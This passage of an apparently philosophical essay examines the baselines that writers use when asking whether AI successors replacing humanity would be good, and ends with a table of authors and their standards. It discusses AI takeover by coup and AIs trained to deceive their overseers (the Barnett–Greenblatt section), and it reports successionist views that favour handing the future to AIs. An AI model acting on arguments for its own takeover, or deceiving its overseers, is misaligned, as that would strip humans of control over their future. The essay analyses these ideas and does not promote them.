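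Asking whether an author would still favor a successor if a better one were possible distinguishes the expected human future from the best feasible future. Suppose a successor is worth 0.6 on the value scale, enough to count as mostly-great. Engineers then discover that a future twice as good is feasible. That future now scores 1, and the successor drops to 0.3, which is too low to count as mostly-great. If humans are unlikely to reach the new best future themselves, the expected human future falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the successor still beats it. An author who now rejects the successor is probably using the best feasible future, unless they only want to wait for the better successor, in which case they are comparing options.

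The outcome an author sets at zero is a weaker clue, because the author may be comparing the future with something else. MacAskill, for example, sets extinction at 0 but asks how far we will fall short of 1, the best feasible future. The zero is more informative when an author assigns it to an AI takeover, because the author has then assumed the answer to the comparison with an empty universe before the argument begins.

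To interpret words such as "waste" and "potential", a reader has to ask what would be lost. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Ord on "heights of flourishing far beyond the status quo", which clearly refers to what we could have. The article finds a problem with the word "us", because human minds and bodies limit how far we can flourish.

What an author expects from the human future can also depend on who the author counts as "us". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successors still want posthumans to replace our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. Someone with that view may expect far more from "the human future" than someone who imagines people much like today's.

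Some authors state their comparison explicitly. Bentham's Bulldog writes that handing over to reflective AIs would be "much better than" locking in current values, keeping human control, or leaving the future to whatever mixture of humans and AIs emerges.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who interviewed Rees, has written an essay, conducted a series of interviews and organized a symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor". Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the symposium, which took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

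"Worthy" can mean better than the alternatives, as in "a worthy winner", or just good enough to merit some support, as in "a worthy cause", so readers can't identify the standard from the word alone. "Deserve" is ambiguous in the same way when The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, describes its interviews as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

His talk at the symposium gives more evidence. As Samuel reports it, he suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He then asked whether humanity is the best carrier. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value we could never dream of, we should let it.

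The talk seems to move between baselines. If the flame gives the universe its value, then a universe without it is worth nothing, and any happy conscious successor would be better. But "further than humans" compares the successor with us. Faggella's case would be stronger if we expected humans to do worse, and much of it would disappear if humans could spread consciousness just as far. The expected human future therefore seems the best reading, though this is uncertain. "Best carrier" could also mean the best feasible future, in which case the first AI able to outdo us might not be worthy either.

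Even on the likeliest reading, Faggella may be comparing a successor with humans who have little help from AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that there was "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". If, for example, humans would produce a future worth 0.01 without advanced AI and one worth 0.08 using it as a tool, a successor that produced a future worth 0.05 would be five times as good as the unaided humans but worse than the option Carson described.

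Samuel describes AI successionists more generally as people who think AIs could become our moral superiors, and who conclude that aligning them with human values is wrong. Calling AIs "superiors" compares their character with ours, rather than their future with ours. And we can't infer from what AIs *could* become how the AIs that companies actually build would turn out.

### Moravec and Sutton on our mind children

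The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early enthusiast for AI succession. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that what awaits us is "not oblivion" but a future in which our artificial descendants take over. He expected humans to benefit from these descendants' work for a time and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away".

"Not oblivion" suggests that Moravec was comparing a future of machines with an empty universe. So does the image of parents and children, because parents die whether or not they have children, and the alternative to leaving descendants is leaving nobody. But a species doesn't have to die as a parent does, so the image leaves out the future in which humans carry on. It's also unclear how far Moravec was recommending succession rather than predicting it, and a forecast that machines will outcompete us doesn't need a baseline. He also thought that people might transfer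 their own minds into machines, in which case some of the descendants would be us. The most natural reading of his optimism is that he was comparing succession with an empty universe, but that reading is only probable.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, has made similar remarks. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), when he discussed the possibility that AI kills everyone, he asked whether it was "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. He told the magazine that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

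Sutton is probably comparing a successor with an empty universe, because the words "go on" would reassure only someone who fears that intelligence and consciousness will end with us. Someone who expects them to continue with humans too would still need to know which of the two futures would be better. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, replying to Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page, accused them of "playing dice with humanity's future". Humanity can lose that bet only if it has a future to lose, so Bengio is assuming that humans would otherwise carry on.

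Sutton's other remarks are harder to place because they aren't comparisons of futures. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children and asking whether parents would want a button that turned a misbehaving child off, which is a claim about how we should treat AIs. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". If he is right, we shouldn't lower a successor's score because its members aren't human. But a successor worth 0.05 without that deduction would still be worse than an expected human future worth 0.08.

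The phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" comes from an essay by David A. Price in the Wall Street Journal. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes these people as "pretty okay" with machines subjugating or replacing us. Like "worthy", "pretty okay" leaves unclear what that outcome is being compared with.

The popular metaphor of humanity as a bootloader for AI leaves the human future out of the comparison. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do, so anyone who accepts the metaphor has already accepted that humans have no future worth comparing with the successor's.

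### Better than everyone dying

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

The author seems to be comparing two AI successors, or perhaps just what would happen to the people now alive. An AI would still exist if AI killed everyone, so the alternative isn't an empty universe, though it looks like one. He leaves out human control because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence any more. If he is wrong, he has left out the most important alternative. He also said that AI rule wasn't his preferred outcome, so he had some better future in mind as well. He can consistently rank the options he thinks are left and still regret losing one he thinks is gone.

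Teslo also overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place. "Better" here means better than humans, but the speakers would still have to say whether they meant humans as they are now or as they would become. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, is more specific. He would "rather" let a godlike AI choose its own direction and ours, provided we were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. He is comparing handing over control with keeping it, and only for one unusually trustworthy successor.

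Teslo's own complaint mostly doesn't depend on a baseline. She asks what democracy would mean under such an AI and when most of humanity would get to consent. Those objections would apply however good the AI's future was.

### "Compared to what?"

In the comments on Barnett's post *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed about AI takeover for several days in December 2023 before either of them brought up the baseline. Greenblatt said he had thought they were discussing how much value we lose if AI takes over, and asked for a number. Barnett replied that the key question was "compared to what?" and gave four numbers, which he said he hadn't thought about much.

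| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

On these figures, an unaligned AI built tomorrow is 85 percentage points worse than an aligned one built tomorrow, 35 points worse than an aligned one built in a century, and only 10 points worse than an unaligned one built in a century.

Much of the dispute disappears once the comparison is specified. Greenblatt guessed that AIs that seized power would achieve perhaps 10–30% of the value humans would, and Barnett's 15% falls within that range. Greenblatt thought Barnett was saying that a takeover would lose little value, while Barnett thought Greenblatt was denying that unaligned AIs might be morally valuable. But Greenblatt considered 10–30% a lot of value. Even before he saw Barnett's figures, he suspected that they were misunderstanding each other and perhaps had only minor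 disagreements about numbers.

Greenblatt and Barnett cited the same post by Christiano against each other. Greenblatt quoted a passage arguing that picturing AI as an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space to maximise profit, is just as realistic as picturing it as our children, though neither comparison is accurate. Barnett took the post to mean that unaligned AIs might be morally valuable even though we should prefer aligned ones. These readings don't conflict, because an unaligned successor can be better than an empty universe and worse than aligned AI.

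Their disagreement about delay survived. If the chance of building an aligned AI were the same now as in 100 years, Barnett's figures would favour building now whenever that chance was above one in six. At exactly one in six, the two options are equal:

1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 15 = 1/6 × 50 + 5/6 × 25 ≈ 29.

If waiting guaranteed success, waiting would be worth 50. Building now would then be better only if the chance of success were already above about 41%. Greenblatt suggested that people who care most about the long-run future should keep waiting until another year of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01–0.1 percentage points, whereas Barnett would build sooner.

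Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed about delay partly because they valued different things. Barnett said he cares about the people now alive, their communities and their present values, as well as happy conscious life in general, and that much of this will be gone in a century. Greenblatt cares mainly about how civilisation uses the resources of the far future, and a century makes little difference to that. So Barnett's 15% and Greenblatt's 10–30% measure different kinds of value and agree less than they seem to.

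Greenblatt and Barnett also still disagreed about what AIs would want. Greenblatt expected that aliens would achieve 50–90% of the value humans would, and that AIs would achieve far less. Barnett found this bizarre, since AIs learn from human data and their developers will try to align them. Greenblatt answered that he was considering only AIs that had seized power, which would be evidence that their developers had failed to align them. He imagined a training process that rewarded AIs for tricking the people overseeing them. Barnett replied that evolution and upbringing reward deception in humans and aliens too. Choosing a baseline can't settle this disagreement, which depends on what training does to an AI's goals.

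Finally, people who agree on the baseline may still be judging different successors. Greenblatt and Barnett, for example, meant different things by "takeover". Greenblatt meant a coup or revolution by AIs, which he thought was about 25% likely. Barnett thought that, depending on the definition, takeover was either nearly inevitable and not inherently bad, or bad but unlikely.

### Two errors of switching baselines

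The most common error is to compare an AI successor with an empty universe and then draw a conclusion about replacing humans.

1. The AIs would be conscious, and their lives would contain more happiness than misery.
2. A universe with their civilisation in it would therefore be better than an empty one.
3. So their civilisation is good enough to replace ours.

On the total view, the second step follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from them. If the successor is worth 0.02 and the expected human future 0.08, the first two steps are true and the replacement still loses 0.06. The argument needs another premise, such as that humans are about to die out or would produce a future worth less than 0.02. That premise may be true, but the argument doesn't include the evidence about humans needed to support it.

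The mirror error begins with the best feasible future.

1. The AI civilisation would achieve only a fifth of what was possible.
2. A takeover would therefore permanently destroy four-fifths of our potential.
3. So humans should stay in control.

The missing premise here is that humans would achieve more than a fifth of the value of the best feasible future. If the expected human future is worth 0.08 on that scale, a successor worth 0.2 is two and a half times as good.

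A quick way to catch both errors is to check whether the author estimates what humans would do with the future. Without that estimate, the author can't show that replacing humans would make the future better or worse. An author who objects only to the lack of consent doesn't need one.

A similar mistake is to switch successors halfway through an argument. An author might argue that some possible AI would deserve to replace us, then conclude that we should welcome the AIs that companies are likely to build. The successor in the last section's main example would be worth 0.5 if it turned out well, but only 0.05 on average.

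### Authors and their baselines

The table covers the main authors whose arguments bear on AI succession, including a few who weren't writing about AI. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases. "Probably" marks an uncertain reading.

| Author | Deciding words | Baseline | What the successor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | "the quality and quantity of the lives that are lived" | Empty universe, in his example of the two wars | Contain more good than bad |
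| Lavazza and Vilaça | Successors in case a disaster kills everyone | Empty universe | Be better than nothing |
| Moravec | "not oblivion" | Probably empty universe | Carry on after us |
| Sutton | "can go on without meat humans" | Probably empty universe | Keep intelligence and consciousness going |
| Danaher | "collective afterlife" | Empty universe at first, then expected human future | Carry on our projects, and do so better than biological children |
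| Rees | "Step Aside", in the title of Faggella's summary | Unclear | Be conscious, and perhaps do better than humans |
| Faggella | "deserve to steer the future" | Probably expected human future | Spread consciousness further than humans would |
| Shiller | Lives significantly better than ours | Expected human future | Provide much better lives at a fairly low cost to us |
| Barnett | "compared to what?" | Expected human future | Do about as well as humans would |
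| Greenblatt | "relative to human control" | Expected human future | Use resources as well as humans would after careful thought |
| Bentham's Bulldog | "much better than" keeping human control | Expected human future | Beat what would happen without a handoff |
| Alexander | "rather let it choose" | Expected human future | Be fully aligned |
| Davidson | "Worse than AI Takeover" | A human seizure of power | Do better than a human dictator |
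| Christiano | Prefers a handover to a 10% risk of extinction | Expected human future with aligned AI | Be worth more than 90% of a future with aligned AI |
| Greaves | What we would lose if humanity died out now | Expected human future, on one of her definitions | Avoid losing a large fraction of that value |
| Yudkowsky | "almost nothing of worth" | Probably best feasible future | Inherit human values in detail |
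| Bostrom | "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential | Best feasible future | Fulfil much of the potential of intelligent life from Earth |
| Ord | "humanity's longterm potential" | Best feasible future | Respond to moral reasons and fulfil much of that potential |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | The 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | Best feasible future | Achieve at least half of that value |
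| MacAskill and Assadi | Futures can fall between worthless and near-best | The other available options, by expected value | Raise the expected value of the future |
| Cohen | "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" | What already exists, with extra weight | Be much better, not just slightly better |
| Scheffler | Preserving what we already value | None | Preserve the things we love, which may include humanity |
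| Conklin | No AIs whose interests are greater than ours | None | Have interests no greater than ours |
| Teslo | "self-determination" | None | Have the consent of most of humanity |
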